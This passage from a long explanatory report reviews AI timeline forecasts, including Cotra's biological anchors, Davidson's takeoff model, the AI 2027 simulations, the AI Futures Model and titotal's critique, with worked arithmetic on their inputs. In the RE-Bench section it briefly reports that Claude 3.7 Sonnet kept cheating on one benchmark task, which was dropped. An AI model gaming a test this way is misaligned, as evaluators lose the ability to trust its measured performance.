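The same framework gives very different dates with other people's inputs. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Marius Hobbhahn used his own inputs and got a median of 2036. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar used inputs from a 2022 tournament of superforecasters, people with strong records on earlier forecasting questions, and got about 2090.

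Most of the difference between 2050 and 2090 came from spending. The superforecasters' answers implied that the cost of the largest training run would double every 8.4 years, whereas Hadshar puts Cotra's average doubling time at 2.5 years. The superforecasters expected the most expensive run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, but Epoch AI's estimates had already passed that figure by 2023. The superforecasters also didn't accept the model. It gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070 with their inputs, while their direct estimate was under 4%, although they were using a stricter definition of transformative AI based on economic growth.

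### Davidson's feedback loops

In Cotra's model, AI does not affect the speed of its own development until the transformative model arrives. Tom Davidson (2023), also at Open Philanthropy, removed that assumption in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. In his model, AI gradually takes over tasks as its effective compute increases, and the automated work speeds up later progress. Epoch AI wrote the code, ran the simulations, and produced *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* to accompany the report.

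The model uses an estimate of how much more effective compute it takes to automate more tasks. In Davidson's central estimate, automating 20% of tasks takes 100 times as much as automating 1%, and automating all tasks takes 10,000 times as much as automating 20%. Automation then speeds up progress by making AI more profitable, which attracts investment in larger training runs. It also speeds up research on chips, which makes computation cheaper, and research on algorithms, which reduces the computation needed for a given capability.

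The algorithm loop can accelerate by itself. In Davidson's model, each doubling of cumulative research effort produces 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency. While people do the research, effort grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI did all of it, each doubling of efficiency would let the same chips do twice as much research. Because 1.25 is greater than one, each doubling in the model would then come sooner than the last, making growth superexponential.

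The loops have a large effect toward the end. At the model's starting growth rate of about 2.5 times a year, a 10,000-fold increase would take ten years. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports that, with the loops, Davidson expected the step from 20% to 100% of jobs to take about three years, and clearly superhuman AI to follow within another year.

Feedback matters much less for the arrival date, because AI has to automate a fair amount of research before it can speed anything up. According to Astral Codex Ten, the median moved from 2053 to 2043. Feedback may not account for the whole ten years, because the two medians don't refer to exactly the same milestone. Davidson was forecasting AI that can do all cognitive tasks as well as a professional.

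### Which inputs were wrong

By 2026 both dates looked too late, even though AI had hardly begun to speed up its own development. Astral Codex Ten attributes this to effective compute growing faster than expected. By its count, Cotra and Davidson expected growth of 3.6 times a year, whereas Epoch AI's data showed 10.7 times, with computation growing 3.6 times a year and algorithms becoming 3 times as efficient. Astral Codex Ten relies on a 2025 report card on Davidson's model, which gives a larger gap, with growth of about 2.5 times a year in the original model and about 12 times in the data.

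According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra and Davidson were fairly close on spending and the price of computation. They didn't model the length of training runs, which also grew. Their biggest error was on algorithms, which they expected to improve by 30% a year, while the measured rate was 200%.

If algorithms become 30 percent more efficient each year, they will be about 14 times as efficient after ten years, compared with about 59,000 times at 200 percent a year, a difference of more than 4,000-fold. At the 2.4-fold yearly growth in Cotra's model, closing that gap takes over nine years, so this one input would put the forecast about a decade behind by 2030.

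Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress had received the least attention of any part of the model. The estimate of its rate came mainly from a 2020 study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 system, had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. Cotra then lowered the rate, reasoning that researchers make faster progress on a narrow, well-defined benchmark than on general ability. Astral Codex Ten cites later research indicating that matching an old system is an easy task with few gains left, while progress at the frontier is much faster. The original rate was therefore already too slow, and Cotra's adjustment made the estimate worse.

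The measured rate of 200% is approximate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 review, lists three estimates in which the computation needed halves every six to eight months, one of which is a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Algorithmic gains are harder to measure than chips or spending, and some may work only on the models researchers developed them for.

The report card also reran Davidson's model. Before any changes, the model predicted AI able to automate the whole economy by about 2040. The measured growth rates alone brought this forward to late 2034. To reproduce the faster algorithmic progress, the report card raised the growth of research effort to 2.4 times a year, because 2.4 to the power of 1.25 is about 3. This makes the model fit the data, but it doesn't show that research effort grew that fast.

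The author made another change that had a larger effect, estimating that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Because Davidson's model links automation to effective compute, this implied that full automation would need about 5,000 times less effective compute than Davidson had assumed. That change alone moved the date to 2032, and the two together moved it to late 2028. The report card's headline date of 2030 is an average over three scenarios that range from 2026 to 2035.

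In these reruns, Epoch AI's growth figures account for only about half of the move to 2030, which Astral Codex Ten attributes entirely to them. The rest depends on the 2.5% estimate, which the report card's author admits is hard to support with data and could plausibly be from 1% to 10%.

### The right structure with the wrong rate

Astral Codex Ten concludes that Cotra's forecast had the right structure, because AI did improve mainly through more computation and better algorithms, but that one badly wrong input made its date about 20 years too late. The conclusion about structure is a reasonable reading of the years since 2020. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, had objected that a new approach to AI would make such calculations irrelevant, but according to Astral Codex Ten this had not happened by early 2026.

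The size of the miss is less certain, because transformative AI has not arrived. The 20-year figure is the gap between Cotra's median and the date forecasters in 2026 expected. The corrected model's date of 2030 agrees with theirs, but both may rest on much of the same evidence. Comparing the model's inputs with researchers' later measurements is a better test.

Holden Karnofsky, then running Open Philanthropy, argued in the Cold Takes post *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the method was never meant to give an exact date. Training one enormous model with 2020 methods is a brute-force approach, so cleverer methods should reach the milestone sooner. The forecast has held up better as a latest plausible date than as a median, but people who plan around a median of 2050 will still prepare too slowly if the milestone comes in 2030.

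Simulating causes also requires extrapolation, because the forecaster must extend trends in spending, prices and algorithmic efficiency. Extending each trend separately helps when the forecaster can foresee a limit on one of them, as Cotra could because a training budget can't outgrow the economy. But the data on each input are often shorter in span and less relevant than the data on AI ability itself. METR's trend line used measurements of language models, whereas Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress came from six image-recognition systems.

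The model also made this weakness hard to see, because Cotra gave the computation requirement a distribution covering many orders of magnitude but used fixed values for the growth rates. Hobbhahn criticized the fixed rates in 2022, arguing that they made the model overconfident. With them, the model gave only about an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, despite the wide spread in the anchors.

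Drawing the growth rates at random would have helped, though probably not enough. In the evidence Cotra cited, the computation needed for a fixed task halved every 13 to 36 months. Later estimates of the halving time for language models are six to eight months. A simulation that drew only from the 13-to-36-month range would never have included the rate Epoch AI later measured.

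## The case for simulating causes: AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

Cotra and Davidson had to guess how much computation human-level AI would need, because nobody had a good measure of how close existing systems were. METR's time horizon gave forecasters a measurement to start from. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, combined it with a feedback loop like Davidson's and drew most of the growth rates at random.

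In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) gives the forecast behind the scenario's first big step, the arrival of a superhuman coder. With 5% of its computing power, a company could run 30 times as many copies of this AI as it has research engineers, and each copy would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The AI doesn't have to be good at deciding which experiments to run.

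Lifland and Jurkovic built two simulations. One extends METR's trend, and the other, which is more detailed, adds up the obstacles between a benchmark and real work. The code for both is public in uvafan's repository *AI 2027 Timelines and Takeoff Simulations*, so anyone can change the inputs and rerun the simulations.

### The inputs to the time-horizon model

The simpler model starts from the 80% time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and calculates how long AI will take to reach the horizon a superhuman coder needs. All task lengths are in working time, so a month is 160 hours and a year is 2,000. Each range in the table is an 80% interval, and the model samples from a lognormal distribution with that interval.

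| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon in March 2025 | 15 minutes, fixed | Same | METR's measurement |
| Doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | Same | METR's trends, weighted by judgment |
| Horizon required | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) | Judgment |
| Chance of exponential growth | 45% | 50% | Judgment |
| Chance of superexponential growth | 45% | 40% | Judgment, with some support from recent data |
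| Chance of subexponential growth | 10% | 10% | Judgment |
| Extra time to become fast and cheap enough | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | Same | Price trends, adjusted by judgment |
| Lead of companies' internal models over public ones | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | Same | Judgment |
| Speed-up of algorithmic progress from a superhuman coder | 8.5 times (2.5 to 40) | 5.5 times (2 to 20) | Judgment |

The doubling time is a compromise between METR's long-run figure of seven months, its figure of 3.5 months since 2024, and a figure of 2.5 months from a separate software benchmark. Lifland and Jurkovic considered the long-run trend the most reliable measurement but thought the recent trends might be a better guide to the future.

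Their required horizons differ by a factor of about 80. Lifland first estimated that an AI able to automate large coding projects would have to complete six-month tasks. He then raised this to ten years on METR's scale, because METR's tasks give clearer feedback than real work and the people METR timed were often neither experts nor familiar with the code. Jurkovic pointed out that these people would have a horizon of only about 90 minutes by METR's scoring, so an AI might outperform humans at many coding tasks long before its horizon reached years.

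The allowance for speed and cost comes from data on how fast the price of a given AI ability falls. Lifland estimated that an AI costing as much as a human would take about seven months to become 30 times faster and cheaper. The model uses four months, because the AI systems METR tested were already cheaper and faster than people.

### One draw without feedback

We can work through a single draw by hand if we leave out AI's help with research. Suppose the draw gives a doubling time of 4.5 months and a required horizon of 250 hours, close to Jurkovic's median. Going from 15 minutes to 250 hours is a thousandfold increase, or about 10 doublings. With exponential growth, that takes 45 months.

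In a superexponential run, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so the doublings take 4.5 months, 4.05 months, 3.65 months and so on. titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, writes this out as a geometric series. (titotal is a computational physicist who blogs under that name and thinks the models have little empirical support.) If the first doubling takes *T* months and each later one takes *r* times as long as the last, *n* doublings take:

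*T* × (1 − *r*ⁿ) / (1 − *r*)

With *r* at 0.9, ten doublings take 29 months. The same formula works for subexponential growth, in which *r* is 1.1. Here are the results for Jurkovic's and Lifland's required horizons, counted from March 2025:

| Growth | 250 hours (10 doublings) | 20,000 hours (16.3 doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| Superexponential | 29 months (August 2027) | 37 months (April 2028) |
| Exponential | 45 months (December 2028) | 73 months (April 2031) |
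| Subexponential | 72 months (March 2031) | 168 months (March 2039) |

The required horizon looks like the least certain input, since Lifland's interval runs from one month to 1,200 years. If growth is exponential, moving from the low end of that interval to the high end lengthens the wait from 42 months to 104. If growth is superexponential, the wait lengthens only from 28 months to 41, because the later doublings are so quick.

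No threshold could take longer than 45 months to reach on the superexponential curve. As *n* grows, the formula approaches *T*/(1 − *r*), which is 4.5 divided by 0.1. The horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, however low it started. The shape of the curve therefore determines whether the required horizon matters much, and the forecasters chose the weights on the shapes mostly by judgment. On every curve, doubling the doubling time doubles the wait.

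The 10% figure also matters, because if each doubling took only 5% less time than the last, the 20,000-hour horizon would arrive after 51 months instead of 37. Yet the April version used exactly 10% in every superexponential run, a weakness it shares with Cotra's model, which also fixed its growth rates.

Lifland and Jurkovic's main argument for superexponential growth was that longer tasks may need few new skills. For people, the step from one-day to two-day tasks seems larger than the step from one-month to two-month ones. They weren't sure this would hold for AI, which had relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning. They also cited the faster trend since 2024, but a trend that has become steeper once may continue at the new rate.

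### The daily loop

The table above leaves out AI's help with research, which shortens every wait. The full simulation treats the months in the table as an amount of work, measured in months of progress at the 2024 pace. It then calculates, day by day, how much of that work gets done.

Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that half of AI progress in 2024 came from better algorithms and half from more computing power. AI speeds up only the algorithmic half, so each day's progress is:

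(*v* + 1) / 2

Here *v* is the speed of algorithmic progress relative to 2024, and the 1 stands for the steady contribution of computing power. The speed *v* rises as the work gets done:

*v* = *m*₀ × (*m*₁/*m*₀)^(*p*/*P*)

*P* is the total work required, and *p* is the amount completed so far. The starting speed *m*₀ is about 1.1 in a typical run, and *m*₁ is the speed once the superhuman coder exists. With Jurkovic's median of 5.5 for *m*₁, daily progress rises from 1.05 days' worth on the first day to 3.25 on the last.

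For the exponential draw with a 250-hour threshold, the total work is 45 months plus 4 for speed and cost, or 49 months. The loop completes it in about 29 calendar months. Subtracting about one month for the companies' internal lead gives July 2027.

Lifland's inputs shorten the wait even more, because he expected a larger speed-up. With the 20,000-hour threshold and the extra 4 months, his exponential and superexponential draws need 77 and 41 months of work, which the loop completes in about 40 and 21 months. After the subtraction, the dates are June 2028 and November 2026. Running the code with Lifland's median inputs gives September 2028 and January 2027, mostly because the median of a lognormal from 2.5 to 9 months is 4.7 months, not 4.5.

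The loop therefore shortens the wait by 40 to 50 percent in these draws. Much of that reduction comes from the formula for *v*, which raises the speed by a constant percentage for each unit of work. With Lifland's inputs, AI triples the pace of algorithmic progress by the time half the work is done. Neither forecaster had data showing that the speed-up would grow this way.

In May 2025 Lifland replaced this part of the model. The original assumed that a lasting increase in research effort would produce a lasting increase in the rate of progress, although discoveries usually get harder to make. The new version followed Davidson in assuming that each doubling of total research effort brings the same amount of progress. This change alone moved the time-horizon model's median 13 months later. Lifland also let the 10% figure vary between runs and made superexponential growth more likely at longer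 horizons, where he thought the argument for it was stronger.

### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland put more weight on the second model because it lists the differences between test tasks and real work. The time-horizon model accounts for all of these differences by raising the required horizon, so it is hard to tell how much of the ten years is due to each one.

This model starts with RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of AI research tasks such as making training code run faster. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of its seven tasks, leaving out one that models could pass by luck and one on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept cheating. They defined saturation as an average score of 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human could achieve in eight hours. The median person scored 0.66 in that time, and the top AI scored about 0.6 when only the best of several attempts counted.

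The forecasters fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, with an assumed upper limit of about 2.0, and the curve reached 1.5 in 2026. But the simulation doesn't use this curve. It draws the saturation date from intervals that the forecasters set themselves, as titotal found by reading the code. Lifland's interval ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026.

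After saturation, the AI still has to overcome a series of obstacles. Each milestone includes all the earlier ones, so the simulation can add up the times between them. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, also made estimates. The table gives medians and 80% intervals in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks, of about a month | 18 (2 to 144) | 16 (1 to 125) | 12.7 (1.7 to 48) | METR's trend, with a judged threshold and doubling time |
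| Large codebases | 3 (0.5 to 18) | 3 (0.5 to 18) | 11 (2.4 to 33.9) | Rough analysis of METR's tasks |
| Vague goals and no automatic tests | 6 (0.8 to 45) | 3 (0.5 to 18) | 18.3 (1.7 to 58) | Mostly judgment, some benchmark data |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 (0.5 to 4) | 1.2 (0.5 to 3) | 2 (0.7 to 5.3) | Judgment |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 (0.5 to 6) | 0.4 (0.1 to 2) | 2.4 (0.5 to 4.7) | Judgment |
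| Speed and cost | 6.9 (1 to 48) | 6 (1 to 36) | 13.5 (4.5 to 36) | Price trends |
| Anything else | 5.5 (1 to 30) | 3 (0.5 to 18) | 14.7 (2 to 58.8) | Judgment |

The simulation calculates the first gap with the same growth curves as the simpler model. Lifland's intervals are half an hour to 15 hours for the 80% horizon at saturation and 8 to 1,000 hours for the required horizon. The medians, about 2.7 and 89 hours, are five doublings apart. The median doubling time is three months by then, so exponential growth would take 15 months to close the gap.

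Even the estimates with some data behind them depend on several judgments. For the gap about vague goals, Lifland started from how much worse models would do on RE-Bench if they couldn't try many solutions and keep the highest-scoring one. He guessed that this would set them back by 1 to 18 months. He multiplied that by 2 to 10, because real projects lack many other kinds of feedback, and then by 10% to 50%, because an AI that had passed the earlier milestones would already have learned to cope with much of this lack of feedback. Jurkovic compared METR's messier tasks with its tidier ones and found that performance on the messier ones lagged by 15 months for tasks under an hour and by 7 months for longer tasks.

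The simulation correlates the lengths of the other six gaps because if one is hard to cross, the rest probably are too. It draws six numbers from bell curves with a correlation of 0.7 and converts each to a percentile. If the percentile for large codebases is the 80th, for example, that gap takes its 80th-percentile length.

Correlation widens the forecast because long gaps no longer tend to cancel out short ones. If six equally uncertain quantities each follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.7 between them makes the spread of their total about twice as wide as if they were independent.

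The computer then runs the total through the daily loop. It halves the growth of computing power from 2029, when companies may be unable to keep increasing spending so quickly, and slows the human contribution to algorithms from about 2028. The loop matters a lot here too, since removing it moves Lifland's median from December 2028 to March 2031.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the group replaced both simulations with the AI Futures Model. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This milestone is somewhat less demanding than a superhuman coder.

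The model measures AI ability by effective compute, and uses METR's trend only to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. The simulation calculates how effective compute would have grown with human researchers alone, and uses the result to convert METR's trend from horizons by date into horizons by effective compute. It then extends the converted trend to the horizon required for an Automated Coder. Lifland put that horizon at around 130 years, much higher than in April.

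This conversion separates how fast effective compute grows from how the time horizon depends on it, which the simpler model had combined. If companies can't buy chips as quickly after 2029, effective compute grows more slowly and every later milestone is delayed. It grows faster if AI speeds up research. The relationship between effective compute and the time horizon can still be superexponential, and it is with most of the group's settings.

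The rest of the model is a loop from effective compute through coding and research back to effective compute.

The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of effective compute. The Automated Coder's level fixes one point on the curve, and an estimate of how much AI already helps programmers fixes another. The curve would level off at 105%, so the share reaches 100% at a finite level of ability.

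People and AI then divide the coding tasks between them. The simulation combines the work done on all tasks into a single amount of coding labor:

coding labor = (average of *G*ᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

*G*ᵢ is the labor on task *i*, and ρ is −2 by default, so extra work on one task is a poor substitute for missing work on another. Suppose AI does half the tasks in almost no time and all the programmers move to the other half, doubling the labor there. The formula then gives about 2.8 times the original coding labor. Adding people or AI systems in parallel has diminishing returns, so the model takes roughly the square root, which reduces the gain to 1.7 times.

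Faster coding helps only if the company has enough computing power to run the resulting experiments. The model calculates the number of experiments from coding labor and experiment compute, then multiplies it by research taste, which is the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of a median one. AI's taste improves with effective compute, and AI replaces researchers once its taste is better than theirs.

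The product is research effort, *R*, which raises the efficiency of the algorithms, *S*, at this rate:

d*S*/d*t* = *S*^(1 − β) × *R*

The exponent β represents how much harder discoveries become as efficiency rises. If β is 0.5 and efficiency quadruples, research effort must double to keep efficiency growing at the same percentage rate. Higher efficiency then raises effective compute, and the loop starts again.

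Until the Automated Coder arrives, most of the feedback comes from faster coding. Afterward, research taste matters more, because running more experiments without better ideas eventually uses up the available compute. The next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, whose taste matches the best human researcher's.

In the AI Futures Model, AI helps much less before it can automate coding than it did in the April models. The group attributed about two years of the difference between the old and new dates to this change. Part of the difference came from diminishing returns, and part from lower estimates of how useful partly automated coding is. Correcting an error in the old interpolation accounted for about half of the reduction in those estimates. Treating experiment compute as a separate input added about another year.

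How strong the feedback will become is very uncertain. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that earlier models, including the AI Futures Project's, merge two effects of AI progress. Greater capability lets AI do more kinds of research tasks, while greater efficiency lets a given number of chips do more of the work AI can already do. Running a million copies of an AI won't complete an essential task that the AI can't do, and a company that can run only a few copies won't speed up research much even if the AI can do every task.

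In Tadepalli's model, progress can keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and people only if each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles both the supply of automated research labor and the research that would be possible if that labor were unlimited. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of effort produces 1.07 doublings of the first (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 doublings of the second (0.60 to 8.22). Both values exceed one in 49% of the simulated draws.

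The criticism applies only partly to the AI Futures Model, because its coding component distinguishes which tasks AI can do from how efficiently it does them. But both depend on effective compute, so one can't stall while the other advances. Tadepalli finds that the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether acceleration lasts, more than all the other inputs together. Existing estimates of this rate differ by a factor of ten, and Cotra's largest error was in a similar quantity.

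### A smaller model as a check

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a note by Thomas Kwa, points out that changing one of them can move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. This parameter sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last, and the same kind of input mattered a lot in the worked example. Kwa doubted that anyone could estimate the parameter well, because the time horizon is too poorly defined.

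Kwa therefore built an alternative model that has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizon. If AI has automated a share *f* of research tasks and does them quickly, people can work on the rest, which speeds up research by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*). Automating half the tasks doubles the speed, and automating 90% multiplies it by ten. The share *f* follows an S-shaped curve in log effective compute and never quite reaches 100%.

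The inputs are mostly educated guesses. Kwa assumed that AI had automated 25% to 50% of AI research tasks in January 2026, and that raising that share from 50% to 73% would take between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. Software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold a year.

In a rough calculation using the middle of both ranges, going from 37% to 99% requires about two million times as much effective compute. If effective compute grew 13-fold every year, that would take 5.7 years, until late 2031. The simulation also includes feedback, diminishing returns and slower growth in compute and staff after 2029, and its median is in 2032.

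Kwa concluded that the AI Futures Model's results are fairly robust to simplification. This is useful evidence about the structure, since it shows a forecaster can get a date in the early 2030s without assuming superexponential horizons or AI with superhuman taste. It is weaker evidence about the date, because Kwa took many parameter values from other timelines models and from conversations with other researchers. Errors in common beliefs about the pace of AI would therefore affect both models. Kwa also thought a backtest was probably impossible, because the model mainly describes the effect of automating AI research, and there was hardly any such automation before 2025.

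### Anchoring on uplift and revenue

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two ways, besides the time horizon, to estimate how capable an Automated Coder must be. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, give two reasons for relying less on the time horizon. The first is that nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The second is that forecasters disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend should be, which can lead to very different dates.

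Their preferred replacement is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so they extrapolate uplift minus 1. The simplest form of the method has three inputs, which Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, estimated as a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder.

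Uplift minus 1 must rise from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings. At five months each, that is 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. If the Automated Coder required an uplift of 40 instead of 20, it would arrive about five months later. By comparison, estimates of the required time horizon differed by a factor of thousands, which could move the date by years.

The current uplift is now a larger source of uncertainty than the threshold. Kokotajlo's lower bound, 1.04, came from a METR study that found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought this was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff put the uplift at 4 on average. With Kokotajlo's other inputs unchanged, the Automated Coder would arrive in about May 2029 if the current uplift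 is 1.2, and in September 2027 if it is 4.

The evidence on the doubling time is no better. Uplift in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to about 3.5 months because the later survey covered a model that was unusually far ahead of the company's trend. They argue that employees who overestimate AI's help don't distort the growth rate unless their bias is growing. But the earlier figure was a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the later one was a geometric mean, so part of the rise could come from changes in who answered and how Anthropic summarized the answers. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

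The advantage of uplift is that these problems concern the present and better studies could solve them, whereas nobody can run a study to find out how many years of human work an Automated Coder's time horizon must cover.

In the full model, uplift replaces the time horizon in setting the automation curve. The current uplift determines where AI is on the curve, and how fast uplift is growing determines how far away full automation is. The AI Futures Project then reads the Automated Coder's level off the curve. The median uplift at that level is 32. Kokotajlo used 20 in the simple version because the full model doesn't account for companies using AI for coding in ways that are less efficient than human work.

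The other new anchor is revenue. Annual revenue at the leading AI company had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which was rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters extended this relationship and guessed how much the leading company would be earning when it built an Automated Coder. They expected revenue to grow five- to sevenfold a year, more slowly than in the past, because it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power companies reserve for customers. Revenue is easy to measure but only an indirect sign of coding ability.

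Each forecaster weighted the three anchors, giving the most weight to uplift. All three anchors led to similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among separate methods would normally be, because the same people chose the inputs for each method and already had a date in mind. They acknowledge that they may have favored values that confirmed their views. They tried to choose inputs before looking at the results, but Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before choosing the uplift inputs.

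### Judgment in the open

These models contain so many guesses that a forecaster could reasonably skip the simulation and just name a date. The AI Futures Project argues that people who name a date also make judgments about research speed, computing power and the abilities that AI still lacks, but they make them in their heads, where nobody can examine them. Builders of a model have to state each judgment separately, and readers who disagree with one can change it and see how much the date moves. The group also says that building models has helped its members find out which of their disagreements matter.

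The May 2025 revision supports this argument. Lifland credits Peter Johnson, an outside reader, with suggesting or inspiring every change, including the one to the treatment of diminishing returns, which moved the median by 13 months. A reader could hardly have found that mistake if the forecast had been only a date. But the benefit depends on the explanation matching the code. The RE-Bench curve, for example, made the saturation date look as if it came from data, when the forecasters had set it themselves.

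The group doesn't treat a simulation's output as its final forecast. In April 2025, Lifland's benchmarks-and-gaps model gave a median date of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but his overall forecast was 2030, partly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model. By August 2026 he thought 2030 looked like the better estimate, and he was still adding time to the new model's dates for the same reason.

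## The case that the data cannot support a date

In June 2025, titotal published a critique of the models behind the AI 2027 forecast. In computational physics, titotal's field, people trust a model if they have strong theoretical reasons for its equations or if it has matched existing data. Titotal concluded that the AI 2027 models met neither standard and that any replacement would probably be shaky too.

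The AI Futures Project published its *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that December. The group disputes most of the critique but concedes several mistakes, for which it paid titotal $500.

### A curve that ends on a fixed date

titotal's main target was the superexponential rule, which applied to 40% to 45% of the runs in the time-horizon model. Call the first doubling time T₀ and the fraction by which each doubling shortens α. In these terms, the most time that any number of doublings can take is T₀/α, or 4.5 months divided by 0.1, and the 45 months end in December 2028.

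titotal rearranged the geometric series to give the horizon *H* at time *t*, starting from *H*₀:

*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × (1 − α*t*/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

The exponent is negative, about −6.6 when α is 0.1, so the horizon goes to infinity as the bracket goes to zero. The formula is meaningless after that point, and titotal got a complex number when using it to calculate the horizon for 2030.

Neither the starting horizon nor the threshold affects the limit. As titotal pointed out, the starting horizon could therefore be a nanosecond and the threshold a trillion years, and the curve would still reach the threshold within 45 months. That takes more than 90 doublings, which would finish about two hours before the limit. With exponential growth, they would take about 35 years.

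A Reddit user, mambo-12345, tried something similar on the published code, lowering the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, but the median moved to 2035. The change adds about 36 doublings, which take 13 years on the exponential curve without help from AI. This explains the later median. On the superexponential curve, the added doublings delay Lifland's ten-year threshold by only eight months.

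The AI Futures Project replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, which shifts the whole curve to the right. Its members think that doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, so each doubling time belongs to a particular horizon. Under this approach, an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would need 16 years for its first doubling and about 160 years to reach 15 minutes.

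This is a good answer to the nanosecond test, but the limit still depends entirely on T₀ and α. The limit would move to September 2032 if α were 5% instead of 10%, and to September 2027 if α were 15%. titotal therefore objected that the April 2025 code put no uncertainty on α. The code also put no uncertainty on the starting horizon, despite the wide error bars on METR's chart.

Lifland's May 2025 update let α vary. The group thought uncertainty about the starting horizon would make little difference. The arithmetic supports this, since halving the starting horizon delays an exponential run by 4.5 months and a superexponential run by less than two months.

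titotal accepted that a curve can be a fair approximation for a few years even if it breaks down later, and the simulation does stop using it once AI reaches the required horizon. But the curve is already very steep by then. At Lifland's ten-year threshold the horizon would be doubling every three and a half weeks, even without AI's help with research. titotal wanted strong evidence for such an unusual curve.

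### The reasons for expecting superexponential growth

One of several reasons Lifland and Jurkovic gave for superexponential growth, in a footnote, was that companies had begun releasing models sooner after training. GPT-4 reportedly came out seven months after its main training ended, and Grok 3 after one month. They thought that correcting for this would make growth look more superexponential, but titotal showed that it would probably do the opposite. Dating both models from the end of training moves GPT-4 back seven months and Grok 3 back one, so the improvement between them took six months longer than the time between their releases. The group withdrew the argument.

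The AI Futures Project had also cited the faster growth of 2024 and 2025. titotal objected that this could just as well be a temporary burst or a new, steeper exponential, and the project agreed that it was weak evidence.

The remaining reasons are theoretical. titotal doubted that moving to longer tasks takes few new skills, especially for language models, which learn from examples. There are many tutorials for short tasks, and an amateur might finish a week-long job by copying code from them, but a year-long job usually takes someone with years of experience.

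The group's main argument by December 2025 was that if AI eventually becomes better than people at coding tasks of every length, no task will be long enough to bring its success rate below 80%, so its horizon will be infinite. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so growth must at some point be faster than exponential. The original write-up had mentioned this argument without endorsing it. titotal had found infinite horizons unreasonable, since a person given unlimited time could accomplish an enormous amount. The group replied that the AI would also get more time and computing power on longer tasks, so it would only have to match what people can do.

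The reply is convincing if AI eventually surpasses people at everything, but it doesn't help with the date. Growth could stay exponential for decades before becoming superexponential. The AI Futures Project answers that a sudden change at the end is less likely than a gradual one that starts earlier, which is a judgment about the curve's shape. In the May update, many runs began as exponential and became superexponential only at longer horizons. titotal pointed out that the recent speed-up couldn't justify those runs, because the model treated growth at current horizons as still exponential.

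Lifland has since become more confident about the direction of the bend, though not about its size. In *50*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, he told Filan (2026) that he put about 90% on superexponential growth. He said that its shape was very hard to set and that this was perhaps the method's biggest limitation. He also said that his belief in eventual superexponential growth didn't depend much on past data.

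To choose α, Lifland had estimated how hard various jumps in task length would be, without first working out what α his estimates implied. Comparing a jump from one to four hours with one from one to four weeks implied an α of 7%. Comparing the jump in weeks with one from one to four years implied 30%. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, a constant α of 7% would put the limit 64 months away, and 30% would put it 15 months away. Lifland settled on a median of 8% for the next model, partly because 30% fitted the past badly. So the data had some influence on his choice, mainly by ruling out an extreme value.

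### Running the model backward

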